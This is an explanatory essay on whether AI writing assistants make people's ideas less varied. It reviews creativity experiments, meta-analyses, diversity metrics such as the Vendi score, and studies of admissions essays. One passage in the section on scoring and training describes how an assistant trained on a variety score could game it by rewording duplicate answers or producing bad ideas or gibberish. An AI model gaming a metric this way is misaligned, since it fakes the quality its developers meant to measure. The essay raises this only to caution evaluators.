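# Can AI systems be evaluated on whether they enhance or homogenize human thinking?

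## What would it mean for an AI to enhance or homogenize thinking?

In research on artificial intelligence, homogenization means that different people's work becomes less varied because they use AI. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied it mainly through creative tasks, such as writing short stories or listing unusual uses for household objects. Much of this research finds that people who use an AI assistant often produce work that readers rate more highly, but that also resembles the work of others who used the assistant. Whether the assistant appears to enhance or homogenize thinking therefore depends on whether one measures the quality of each person's work or the variety across people.

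### Creativity, originality and divergent thinking

Most researchers call a piece of work creative if it is both new and useful. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, say this definition is widely accepted but hard to turn into a score. If a judge marks each idea out of ten for novelty and for usefulness and averages the two, "Eat the brick" could get ten for novelty and zero for usefulness, and so score the same overall as an idea that gets five for each. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the marks instead of adding them, so that a zero for either gives zero overall. Singla, Ravichander and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-Creativity*, also list surprise as a criterion, meaning that the idea is not obvious, alongside novelty and value.

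Originality is narrower than creativity. It is how uncommon an idea is, which depends on whose ideas it is compared with. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) draws on Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new to human knowledge as a whole. In practice, raters often rely on a rougher sense of what people usually come up with.

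Divergent thinking is the ability to produce many different answers to an open question, while convergent thinking means finding the one answer that fits. Psychologists often test divergent thinking and draw conclusions about creativity in general, but *Employing Verbal Divergent Thinking to Mitigate Cognitive Decline*, a review, treats it as only one of the abilities that make up creativity. On that view, a higher score on a divergent-thinking test does not by itself show that someone has become more creative.

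The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and they write by predicting one piece after another. Two people who ask the same model the same question therefore draw on the same set of likely answers.

### Four people and a brick

Suppose four people each name one unusual use for a brick, first alone and then with help from the same AI assistant. A judge scores each answer out of ten.

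| | Alone | Mark | With the assistant | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Doorstop | 4 | Grind it into pigment for red paint | 7 |
| Boris | Bookend | 4 | Heat it and use it to warm a bed | 6 |
| Carla | Paperweight | 3 | Grind it into pigment for red paint | 7 |
| David | Step for reaching a shelf | 5 | Drill holes in it for solitary bees | 6 |

A researcher who studies individuals reports a gain, because all four people improved and the average mark rose from 4 to 6.5. A researcher who studies the group reports a loss, because there are now three different ideas instead of four. Both are right. Measuring variety requires comparing the answers with each other, and the marks alone don't show that two of them are the same.

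The four people might not notice this, either. Ines knows that her second answer is better than a doorstop, but she can't see Carla's. Mikeda (2026) argues in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* that people working with AI normally check whether the result is well made and have little reason to ask whether another person would have produced much the same thing. Mikeda doesn't test this theory with an experiment, but it fits the brick case well.

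In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran an experiment with the same structure, in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories and some could request story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories by writers who could request up to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by writers without AI. Each reader saw only six stories, so readers had little chance of noticing that similar plots kept recurring.

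Doshi and Hauser measured how similar the stories were to each other using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The stories of writers with access to AI were closer to the rest of their group than the unaided stories were to theirs. The difference was modest, between 0.7 and 0.9 points on a scale where the unaided stories spanned about eight. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but the writers together produce a narrower range of stories.

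Marks out of ten and distances between embeddings are on different scales, so researchers convert results into standardized effect sizes to compare them. The usual one, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Hedges' g is the same quantity with a correction for small samples.

Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, give a case where the raw numbers are visible too. Their students wrote one story without AI and, on a second day, another with ChatGPT. Among those whose instructions were to let the AI do the work and merely approve it, ratings of how interesting the stories were fell from 4.96 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale. That is a d of −0.22, usually considered small. (The unaided day always came first, so practice or fatigue may account for some of the change.)

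The best pooled figure for variety is larger. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, finds that AI-assisted ideas are less diverse than unaided ones, with an effect size of g = −0.863. If the scores follow a bell curve, about four in five unaided scores lie above the average assisted score. But the estimate is based on six experiments from four studies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.33 to −0.40, from a very large loss to a fairly modest one. An effect size also doesn't show whether the loss matters to anybody.

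### The product, the thinker and the comparison

Ines's second answer earned a 7, but we can't tell from the score whether she thought any better. She may have copied the pigment idea word for word from the assistant, or the assistant may have mentioned crushing bricks for a garden path and she thought of paint herself. The judge sees the same text in both cases. *The Manic Idea Creator?*, a meta-analysis on bipolar disorder and creativity, explains Runco's distinction between creative performance, which is what someone actually achieves, and creative potential, which is the capacity to have original and effective ideas. Ratings of AI-assisted work are evidence of performance, and are evidence of potential only to the extent that the work came from the person.

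The same caution applies to homogenization. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews evidence that when language models polish people's posts and essays, the texts become more alike in complexity and reveal less about the author's age, politics or personality. This is evidence about expression, because a writer could delegate the prose and still hold the same thoughts as before. Other studies in the review bear more closely on thought. People who wrote with a model that had a built-in opinion about social media moved towards that opinion in a later survey of their own attitudes.

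One way to learn about the thinkers themselves is to take the assistant away, give the four people a shoe, and see what they come up with. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon (1991) made the relevant distinction for computers in general, separating changes in performance that occur only while a person is using the tool from changes that are more general and last longer. Kumar and colleagues make a similar distinction with a sports analogy from Hofman and colleagues. An AI can act like steroids, which raise performance now but may do harm later, like sneakers, which help only while they are worn, or like a coach, who helps people get better at doing the task themselves. A study that ends while people are still using the assistant cannot show which of these effects the AI had.

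Kumar and colleagues' experiment on divergent thinking shows that AI's measured effect on originality can depend on whether people are tested while they have AI help or afterward. They had 460 people find uses for three objects, some with help from GPT-4o and some without, and then had everyone work alone on another object. While the help was available, the originality of the groups' ideas did not differ significantly. On the last object, people who had earlier received AI-written thinking strategies scored lower on originality than people who had received no AI help.

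Each of these results also depends on what the assistant is compared with. The four people did better with the assistant than with no help, but they might have done equally well with a search engine or a friend who keeps bees. Lee and Chung (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity*, found that people produced more creative ideas with ChatGPT than with Google or with no technology. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT*", reproduced the main results from the original data and reported effect sizes from slight (d = 0.32) to huge (d = 1.88).

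*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) compared how well groups of people, groups of AI agents and mixed groups searched for good solutions. The mixed groups did best. They converged faster on valuable solutions, which counted as success in that task, although convergence counts as a loss in the brick task.

Whether AI reduces variety at all can depend on the baseline. People repeat each other without AI. If a hundred people were asked what to do with a brick, many would probably say "doorstop". Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, therefore use the overlap among unaided people on the same task as their baseline and attribute only the excess to the AI. If two of the four would have said "doorstop" anyway, the two identical pigment answers don't make the group's ideas less varied. A search engine might also produce a duplicate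 if Ines and Carla both clicked on the first result, and so might the beekeeping friend if all four phoned the same one. But the friend can't advise hundreds of millions of people, and that scale is what worries Sourati and colleagues.

### Scoring a system and training it on the score

Suppose we score the brick task by the share of answers that differ from one another. The four people score 4 out of 4 alone and 3 out of 4 with the assistant. A researcher can use this measure to evaluate assistants by running the same task with several of them and publishing the results. For that purpose the measure can be fairly rough, because it only has to put the assistants in about the right order, given the kinds of answers they ordinarily produce.

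A score has to meet a much higher standard if it is used to train a model. In a typical set-up, the model generates many answers, a program scores them, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the only part of this process that represents what the developers meant by variety, so training can reinforce anything that raises it. If the program counts differently worded answers as different ideas, the assistant can reach 4 out of 4 by giving Ines "pigment for red paint" and Carla "red colouring for paint". It can also do this by giving Carla a bad idea, or gibberish.

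A measure that developers train on therefore has to be accurate for answers no one has seen yet, including strange ones that appear only because training searches for a higher score. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. The boundary between using a measure for evaluation and using it for training is also blurry. A company that builds twenty versions of an assistant and releases the one with the highest score has begun to optimize for the score, even if it never trained on it.

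Azad and Baten want developers to have a quantity that can be "monitored, compared, or optimized before deployment". They calculate it by comparing answers the model generates by itself with a separate set of unaided human answers. This makes it easy to compute, but it doesn't measure the variety of what people write after using the model. Singla and colleagues see the same problem in creativity benchmarks generally, because it is still unclear whether making a model more creative on its own makes people more creative when they work with it. Training could raise the assistant's score while Ines and Carla still end up with the same answer as each other.

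Whether AI systems can be evaluated on their effect on human thinking depends on several questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. Part of the issue is empirical: whether AI use reduces variety across people relative to a stated baseline, and whether any of that effect lasts after the use ends. If it does, evaluators still need a measure that tracks ideas and not just wording, and even such a measure may fail once developers optimize for it.

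Better measurement will not settle who may decide what better thinking is. Sourati and colleagues, who want developers to treat human diversity as a central criterion, accept that too much of it makes coordination and communication harder. Variety helps a group looking for new uses for a brick, but people building a wall together probably want one method of laying bricks. A developer who trains an assistant to increase variety has to judge which situation its users are in, and may well do so without asking them.

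## How is the variety of a set of ideas measured?

To measure variety, researchers need a rule for how similar two ideas are and a way to combine many such comparisons into one number. A crude rule is enough for the four people and the brick, where two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are the same idea and 0 if they are not. When the four use the assistant, only Ines's and Carla's answers match. The common measures all show less variety in the assisted answers than in the unaided ones, but they differ on how much less. With essays and stories, one measure can show a fall in variety when another does not.

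### Averages over pairs

The most popular measure is the average similarity over all pairs of ideas. A set of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the formula is:

mean pairwise similarity = (sum of the similarities of all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Four answers make six pairs, and one pair matches, so the mean similarity is 1/6, or about 0.17. It would be 0 if all four answers differed. Many papers subtract the mean similarity from 1 and call the result the mean pairwise distance, which is 0.83 here.

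For longer texts, researchers usually calculate similarity from embeddings. The standard choice is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

u · v is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Azad and Baten instead use (1 + cos)/2, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. On their scale, two texts at right angles have a similarity of 0.5, so the same number can mean different things in two papers.

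Another approach is to average all the embeddings into a central point and measure how far each text lies from it. If different ideas have embeddings of length 1 at right angles to each other, the mean squared distance from the centre is 0.75 for the unaided answers and 0.625 for the assisted ones. For embeddings of length 1, this figure always equals (n − 1)/n times the mean pairwise distance, so reporting both adds no further evidence. The central point is useful mainly because it gives each text its own score. Ines and Carla each have a squared distance of 0.375, while Boris and David, whose ideas nobody shared, each have 0.875.

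Human raters can instead mark how alike each pair of ideas is, and the researcher averages the marks with the same pairwise formula. People can often see that two differently worded answers are the same idea, but comparing 100 ideas means rating 4,950 pairs. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that such judgements are feasible only for small sets of texts. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) adds that people tend to confuse the variety of texts with their quality. Readers often prefer AI-assisted work, so they might credit it with more variety than it has.

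### Counts and effective numbers

A researcher can also group equivalent ideas and count the groups. The assisted brick answers score 3 out of 4 by this method. Padmakumar and He (2023) automated it for argumentative essays in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* A language model summarized each essay in about seven key points, an algorithm grouped similar points, and the researchers divided the number of groups by the number of points.

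A plain count gives an idea that 90 people had the same weight as an idea that one person had. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a remedy from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its "effective number" of species. Their method starts with a table of the similarity between every idea and every other idea, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing each entry by n gives a table whose eigenvalues, written λ, are never negative and add up to 1. (Eigenvalues are numbers that summarize the structure of such a table. When ideas either match completely or not at all, the nonzero ones are simply the shares of answers that went to each distinct idea.) The score is then:

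Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Half of the assisted brick answers are pigment, a quarter are the bed warmer and a quarter are the bees. The sum is ½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ¼ ln 4, or about 1.04, and exp(1.04) is about 2.83, so the set is as varied as 2.83 completely different, equally common ideas. The score would be 4 if all four answers were different and 1 if they were identical. The same calculation works when answers are partly similar, so the researcher doesn't have to decide where one idea stops and the next begins.

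Friedman and Dieng object that average similarity becomes less sensitive as variety grows. Suppose a large group's answers split evenly among two unrelated ideas, then four, then eight. The Vendi score doubles each time, while the mean pairwise distance rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and can never pass 1.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores, with a setting called the order that controls how much rare ideas count. For the assisted brick answers, order 0 gives 3, the number of different ideas. Order 1 gives the ordinary score of 2.83, and order 2 gives 2.67. At infinite order the score is 2 and depends only on how common the most common idea is.

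Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on series of datasets built so that only one aspect of variety changed. That aspect was the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the categories were from each other. A good measure should rank the datasets in each series from least to most varied. On sentences from Wikipedia, mean pairwise distance did about half as well as it had on simulated data, and they advise against using it. Graph entropy, which summarizes a network built from the embeddings, did best overall, followed by the Vendi score.

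I don't think this settles the matter for creativity research. Each of their datasets had 10,000 items, and the real texts were single sentences, whereas Padmakumar and He compared 300 essays.

The average over pairs is also useful in small samples because its expected value does not depend on how many people took part. Suppose people choose at random among ten equally popular uses for a brick. Four people will name 3.4 different uses on average, so 86% of their answers are distinct. Forty people will name 9.9 on average, so 25% of their answers are distinct. The chance that any two people give the same answer is 10% in both cases. Researchers who use counts or Vendi scores therefore have to compare groups of equal size.

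### What each further essay adds

Moon, Green and Kushlev, in *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, measured variety by the diversity growth rate, which is the amount of new content that each additional text adds to a set.

An early analysis of college admissions essays by Moon, Kronthal and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Generated Content Achieves More Divergence than LLM-Generated Content*, gives the steps. They scored single essays for semantic distance, multiplying the scores by 1,000. Then they repeatedly drew random sets of 2 to 34 essays, scored each set, and subtracted the average score of a single essay. Finally they fitted a curve to the gains:

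gain(n) = a + b × ln n

The slope b is the growth rate. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of the number of essays adds the same amount, about 0.69 × b.

The slope was 0.59 for 200 human essays picked at random from an archive of about 50,000. It was 0.77 for 200 essays by applicants spread evenly over six racial and ethnic groups, and 0.04 for 200 essays by GPT-4. On the fitted curves, a set of 34 randomly picked human essays scores 5.1 points higher than a single one, while a set of 34 GPT-4 essays scores only 0.7 points higher. Single essays differed much less, averaging 830 for the randomly picked applicants and 827 for GPT-4. These results show that GPT-4's essays repeat much of the same content, but they don't measure how many ideas are missing, because the points have no natural unit.

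The published paper covers three preregistered studies (the researchers committed to their plans in advance) with 2,200 admissions essays in total. Each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, and the gap widened as the sets of essays grew. Changing the prompts and the model's settings did not eliminate the gap.

These studies compare essays by people with essays by a model working alone. They don't compare unaided applicants with applicants who had help. This difference matters a lot for personal statements, because an applicant who asks for help supplies details about their family, school and summer job that a model working alone has to invent. *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, by Ghods, Liu and colleagues, found that the gap between human and model stories disappeared once the model received a little context, such as the opening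 of a human story. The study was a student class project, and Ghods, Liu and colleagues warn that the result may reveal more about flawed metrics than about homogenization.

### How finely to divide ideas

The unaided brick answers were a doorstop, a bookend, a paperweight and a step. They count as four ideas, but three use the brick as a weight. If a researcher counts those three as one idea, the assistant increases measured variety instead of reducing it.

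| Measure | Alone, four separate uses | Alone, weights grouped | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Matching pairs out of 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Vendi score | 4 | 1.75 | 2.83 |

Both groupings are valid. Someone who needs a doorstop may not care about bookends, but someone looking for new products to make from waste bricks would probably see three versions of one idea.

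Padmakumar and He had to make the same choice when they set the threshold at which their algorithm merged key points. At the strictest setting they report, 98% of the key points in unaided essays were distinct, and at the loosest, 54%. For essays written with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, the figures were 95% and 49%. Changing the threshold therefore affected the score far more than using the AI did. Still, the InstructGPT essays scored lower at every threshold, which is much better evidence than a gap at one setting. However, the algorithm measured similarity by shared words, so it could count two key points as distinct when they made the same argument in different language.

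Even when people agree on which ideas count as the same, the share of ideas that overlap doesn't determine how many distinct ideas there are. In an experiment described in the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, people invented toys using a brick and a fan, and 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared overlapping concepts. If 94 ideas out of 100 each match at least one other, the set could contain as many as 53 distinct ideas, if the 94 form 47 pairs, or as few as seven, if they form one large group.

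### Words, structure and meaning

Measures of lexical overlap skip the question of ideas and compare wording. Many of them count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

n-gram diversity = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

The two wordings of the pigment idea, "pigment for red paint" and "red colouring for paint", contain eight words in total. Five are distinct, which gives a score of 0.63. All six two-word runs are distinct, which gives the maximum score of 1. ROUGE-L measures similarity by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Here that sequence is two words out of four, so the similarity is 0.5.

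This gap between words and ideas appears in real essays too. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues found in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* that after ChatGPT's release, applicants' essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas. A researcher who measured only vocabulary would have concluded that the essays had become more diverse.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reported that when language models polished people's texts, the variance of writing complexity fell by 21–50%, but the core content survived. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures spread on one feature at a time.

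Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, used variance to study the structure of essays. They had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three different prompts. The variance in how the essays held together fell by 70–78%, but the essays came to differ more in the plurality of their perspectives. An average over all the structural features could have hidden both changes. (No student took part in the rewriting, and another language model scored the features, so the title's question about student thinking remains open.)

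Embeddings are supposed to capture meaning, but they also vary with style, topic and length. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked language models to revise essays that people had written in 2021. The revisions moved the essays' embeddings a long way in a common direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. Human revisions moved them less, and in more varied directions. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models changed what the essays meant, which fits poorly with Sourati and colleagues' finding that core content survives.

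Shifting all the embeddings in the same direction can raise their cosine similarity even if the texts stay equally far apart. Suppose two essays have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a revision adds 1 to the last entry of each. The straight-line distance between them is still 1.41, but their cosine similarity has risen from 0 to 0.5. A researcher using cosine similarity would report a large loss of diversity, while one using distance would report none. A shared topic can raise cosine similarity in the same way, so it is better to compare each essay only with others on the same topic, as Padmakumar and He did.

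Text length distorts measures of wording in particular. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports compression ratios, which divide the size of a collection of texts by its size after a program such as gzip has compressed it. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity. The ratio was 2.62 for full news articles and 2.37 for the first three sentences of the same articles, because the full articles contained more text, not because the journalists' writing had become more repetitive. Scores that average over pairs of texts were less sensitive to length, but still affected by it. Cutting every text to the same length helps, but researchers then have to recompute all the scores whenever they add a source with shorter texts.

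### Losing the rare ideas

An average can also barely change while most of the unusual ideas disappear. For example, 90 out of 100 unaided people might say "doorstop" while the other ten each name a different use. With an assistant, 90 might still say "doorstop" while the other ten all say "red pigment". The number of distinct ideas falls from 11 to 2, and the Vendi score falls from 1.74 to 1.38, but the average, which here is the share of pairs that differ, falls only from 19.1% to 18.2%.

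If rare ideas are what matters, it is better to measure directly what share of the human ideas also appears in the other set. *Argument Collapse* (2026) does this for essays on public debates, comparing human writers with five language models working alone. A typical model produced only 50–55% of the distinct main arguments that people made, and often missed the narrower ones tied to a particular situation. In debates from the *New York Times*, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Even among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of human supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

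### What a result has to state

A headline such as "AI cut diversity by 10%" leaves out most of these choices. Readers need to know whether the unit is a person or an idea. In Azad and Baten's human baseline, 109 people gave 3,047 uses for five objects, and pooling all the uses would mix the variety within each person's list with the variety across people. Readers also need to know the level measured (words, structure or ideas) and how similarity was judged, including which embedding model was used. Su and colleagues found that mean pairwise distance detected differences in balance poorly with one embedding model and well with another.

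The baseline should come from people doing the same task without AI, with the number of texts in each group stated and preferably equal. Otherwise a difference in topic, length or sample size can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Estimating uncertainty takes more care because pairs are not independent observations. A hundred essays make 4,950 pairs, but each essay appears in 99 of them, so one unusual essay affects 99 pairs. If Boris had also said "pigment", the number of matching pairs in the brick example would have risen from one to three. A margin of error calculated as if every pair were independent will usually be far too small.

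The usual remedy is to draw whole people at random, with repeats allowed, recompute the measure for each draw and report how much it varies. Azad and Baten resample authors in this way for stories. For marketing slogans they resample the slogans themselves, although 95 people wrote 659 of them, so the resulting intervals may be too narrow. To compare two groups, researchers can shuffle the group labels many times and count how often chance produces a gap at least as large as the real one. Padmakumar and He used this kind of test for key points, but their 300 essays came from only 38 writers, and essays by the same writer are not independent either.

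Moon and colleagues' early analysis of admissions essays has a similar problem. Its regression uses 99 data points, each an average over overlapping draws from the same 600 essays, so the tiny p-values overstate the certainty. The gap between slopes of 0.59 and 0.04 is wide enough that it may well hold up in a stricter test, which would have to resample the essays and refit the curve each time.

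## Do people who work with AI produce more similar ideas?

In most experiments, people who work with AI produce more similar ideas, but estimates of the effect's size differ by more than a factor of two. The experiments give the best evidence that AI is the cause, because participants are randomly assigned to work with or without it. Studies of real essays and scientific papers cover far more people, but researchers usually can't tell which writers used AI.

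### Story ideas from GPT-4

The best-known experiment is Doshi and Hauser's story-writing study, which randomly assigned writers to three groups. The first wrote without AI, the second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories, without knowing at first that AI was involved.

Access to one GPT-4 idea raised stories' ratings by 5.4% for novelty and 3.7% for usefulness, and access to five raised them more. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a divergent-thinking test, in which they named ten words as different from each other as possible. With up to five ideas available, low scorers' stories improved by 10.7% for novelty and 11.5% for usefulness. This brought them level with the high scorers, whose ratings hardly changed. Writers' opinions of their own stories did not differ significantly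 between those with and without access to GPT-4.

Access to one AI-generated idea raised the similarity between stories by 0.87 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Doshi and Hauser report these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of the unaided stories' scores. But a range depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so a standard deviation is a better measure. If the scores follow a bell curve, a range of 8.1 points across the 95 unaided stories implies a standard deviation of about 1.6. Both effects are then roughly half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call medium.

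Eighteen of the 100 writers who could request one AI idea never did, and neither did five of the 98 who could request up to five. Doshi and Hauser kept them in their groups, because otherwise they would have been comparing self-selected writers with the unaided ones. Reading an AI idea therefore probably has a slightly larger effect than the one they measured.

They also checked whether writers followed GPT-4's suggestions. Stories written without AI had an average similarity of 82.9 to an AI idea on the same topic, which their writers had never seen. In the groups with access to AI, the average was a little over four points higher. Writers evidently stayed fairly close to GPT-4's ideas, so their stories would converge whenever it gave different people similar ones. An extension of the experiment, *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation*,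 generated the story ideas with ten different AI personas to counter this convergence.

### A toy made from a brick and a fan

Lee and Chung had people come up with ideas using ChatGPT, Google or no technology, and measured how creative each idea was. Lennart Meincke, a research fellow at Wharton's Mack Institute, and his colleagues reanalyzed the data to see how much the ideas overlapped. The ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine.

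The most extreme case was the toy task, in which nearly all the ChatGPT users' ideas overlapped, while every idea from people working without ChatGPT was unique. Several ChatGPT users gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The shared name is stronger evidence of similar ideas than a high similarity score, which might only reflect a shared writing style.

The two analyses are compatible because one scored each idea on its own and the other compared the ideas with one another. Whether ChatGPT is good for brainstorming depends on how many different ideas a person needs. The overlap is a problem for a toy company that collects a hundred proposals in the hope of finding several different products, but not for a parent who needs one toy for a rainy afternoon.

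Thirty-seven of the 45 comparisons support the pattern, but they are not independent tests. They all draw on Lee and Chung's experiments, so an unusual group of ChatGPT users in one experiment could affect several comparisons at once. More reassuringly, the pattern held when Meincke and colleagues used other measures of similarity. One experiment showed no clear drop in diversity, and they suspect its task was so restrictive that ideas could hardly vary even without AI. They also note that participants often typed similar prompts, so the users may have caused some of the convergence themselves.

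Any tool that gives everyone the same stimulus might make their ideas more alike, whether or not it uses AI. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models*, therefore compared ChatGPT with a creativity tool that did not use AI. According to a summary by Inoshita and colleagues, ChatGPT users produced more ideas each, but their ideas were more alike as a group. The experiment had only 36 participants, so its estimate of the size of the difference is imprecise.

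Most of these experiments observed each person for a single session. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 students for a week and gave 31 of them ChatGPT on the five middle days. On the first day, when nobody had it, the two groups' answers were about equally similar (average cosine similarities of 0.35 and 0.36), so a difference at the start doesn't explain the later gap. Over the next five days, average similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.59 in the ChatGPT group and from 0.30 to 0.48 in the other. Even the unaided students' similarity varied widely from one day's tasks to the next. Liu and colleagues report that some of the gap between the groups remained a month later, when everyone worked without ChatGPT.

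### Two meta-analyses, two sizes of effect

*Generative AI and Creativity*, the meta-analysis by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, finds a gain in individual creativity (g = 0.27) as well as the loss of diversity mentioned earlier (g = −0.86). The gain is based on 21 effect sizes from 12 studies, with a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.53, and it loses statistical significance if any one of certain results is left out. The loss is based on only six effect sizes from four studies, but it stays significant whichever one is left out.

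The gain is measured in standard deviations of creativity scores and the loss in standard deviations of diversity scores. Neither unit converts into the other, so although the figure for the loss is three times as large, it doesn't show whether the loss outweighs the gain.

The average of −0.86 also hides large differences between experiments. I², the percentage of the variation in results that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, is 93.7%. I² doesn't measure how far apart the true effects are, but their standard deviation does, and Holzner and colleagues' figures put it at about 0.56. The range within two standard deviations of the average is −1.98 to 0.25, so a new experiment with another task or another assistant could find a very large loss of variety or even a slight gain.

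Much of this spread comes from one outlier. Without it, the average loss is 0.66 and the standard deviation of the true effects falls to 0.26, so the range within two standard deviations of the average is −1.17 to −0.14. If these estimates are right, nearly every experiment would find some loss, but five results are too few to estimate the spread with any confidence.

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, one of the four studies, also seems out of place. The study, which involved 59 people and 60 models, appears to compare people's stories with stories that models wrote alone, not with stories by people who had AI help. Models working alone can repeat each other much more than their users do, so including this study may exaggerate the loss. It can't account for the whole loss, because the average is at least 0.65 no matter which single result one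 removes.

In the second, larger meta-analysis, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average as d = 0.334, where a positive value means greater similarity. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of AI-assisted scores would be above the unaided average for similarity, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

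A single study often contributes several effect sizes, and treating them as independent would make the average look too precise. De Rooij and Biskjaer therefore used a three-level model, which distinguishes chance variation in each result, differences between results within a study, and differences between studies. The effect remained across their sensitivity analyses, and publication bias did not explain it.

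The mix of tasks is one plausible reason why their estimate is so much smaller. Holzner and colleagues' four diversity studies involved short stories, research proposals and business ideas. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the later review also covered divergent-thinking tests and visual art. De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest homogenization when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and less when they listed uses for an object. The brick task may therefore understate what happens when people use AI at work. Meincke and colleagues' exception doesn't fit this pattern perfectly, because they attributed the absence of an effect to a very constrained task. Perhaps homogenization occurs only when a problem is narrow enough that the model tends to give the same answer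 but broad enough that people give different ones.

The later review also included published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Many people in the "after" groups may never have used AI, which would pull the average towards zero.

Another possible reason is purely statistical. An effect size is a difference divided by a standard deviation, which researchers can calculate over pairs of texts or over single texts. Suppose AI raises average similarity by one point. If similarity varies across pairs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the effect size is 0.2. But if researchers first average each text's similarity to all the others, much of the variation between pairs cancels out. The standard deviation might then be 1.6 points, which makes the effect size about 0.6.

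The lower estimate is probably the better guide to the average, since it draws on many more studies and includes only those that compared people with AI to people without it. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* calls the effect subtle in isolated instances but consequential when many people use similar systems. Both can be true, as in the earlier example of people choosing at random among ten equally popular uses for a brick. If AI cut the ten uses to eight, the chance that two people match would rise only from 10% to 12.5%. Four people would name 3.3 different uses on average instead of 3.4, and nobody would notice the difference. Forty people would name 8.0 instead of 9.9, almost two fewer.

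### College essays and scientific papers

To see whether writing has changed outside experiments with a few hundred volunteers, Moon and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found that essays became more similar to one another, and that sentences within the same essay became more alike in meaning, even as the vocabulary became more varied.

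Raters judged the later essays to be more creative. Even when they considered many essays together and could have noticed the repetition, the more varied vocabulary influenced their judgment more than the similarity of the ideas. An evaluation that asks readers whether a set of texts is diverse could therefore miss that the ideas have become more alike.

Scientific papers show a similar trend. *AI与人* ("AI and people"), a Chinese newspaper article by Liu Xia (2026) based on a feature in *Nature*, describes a study of more than 400,000 papers in the Web of Science database. After ChatGPT's release, the papers became more similar in content and style, and authors published more papers each. The higher output makes the similarity harder to interpret, because a scientist's own papers usually resemble each other. Average similarity could therefore rise just because each scientist publishes more.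 To rule this out, researchers would have to compare only papers by different authors.

A more general problem with all before-and-after studies is that ChatGPT was not the only thing that changed. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions, which may have changed what minority applicants wrote about, and Moon and colleagues found the strongest trends among minoritized applicants. They addressed this problem with three controlled experiments, some of them with applicants from the original data, in which AI use did produce more varied words and more similar ideas. The experiments show that AI can cause this pattern, but not how much of the change among all 372,793 applicants it caused.

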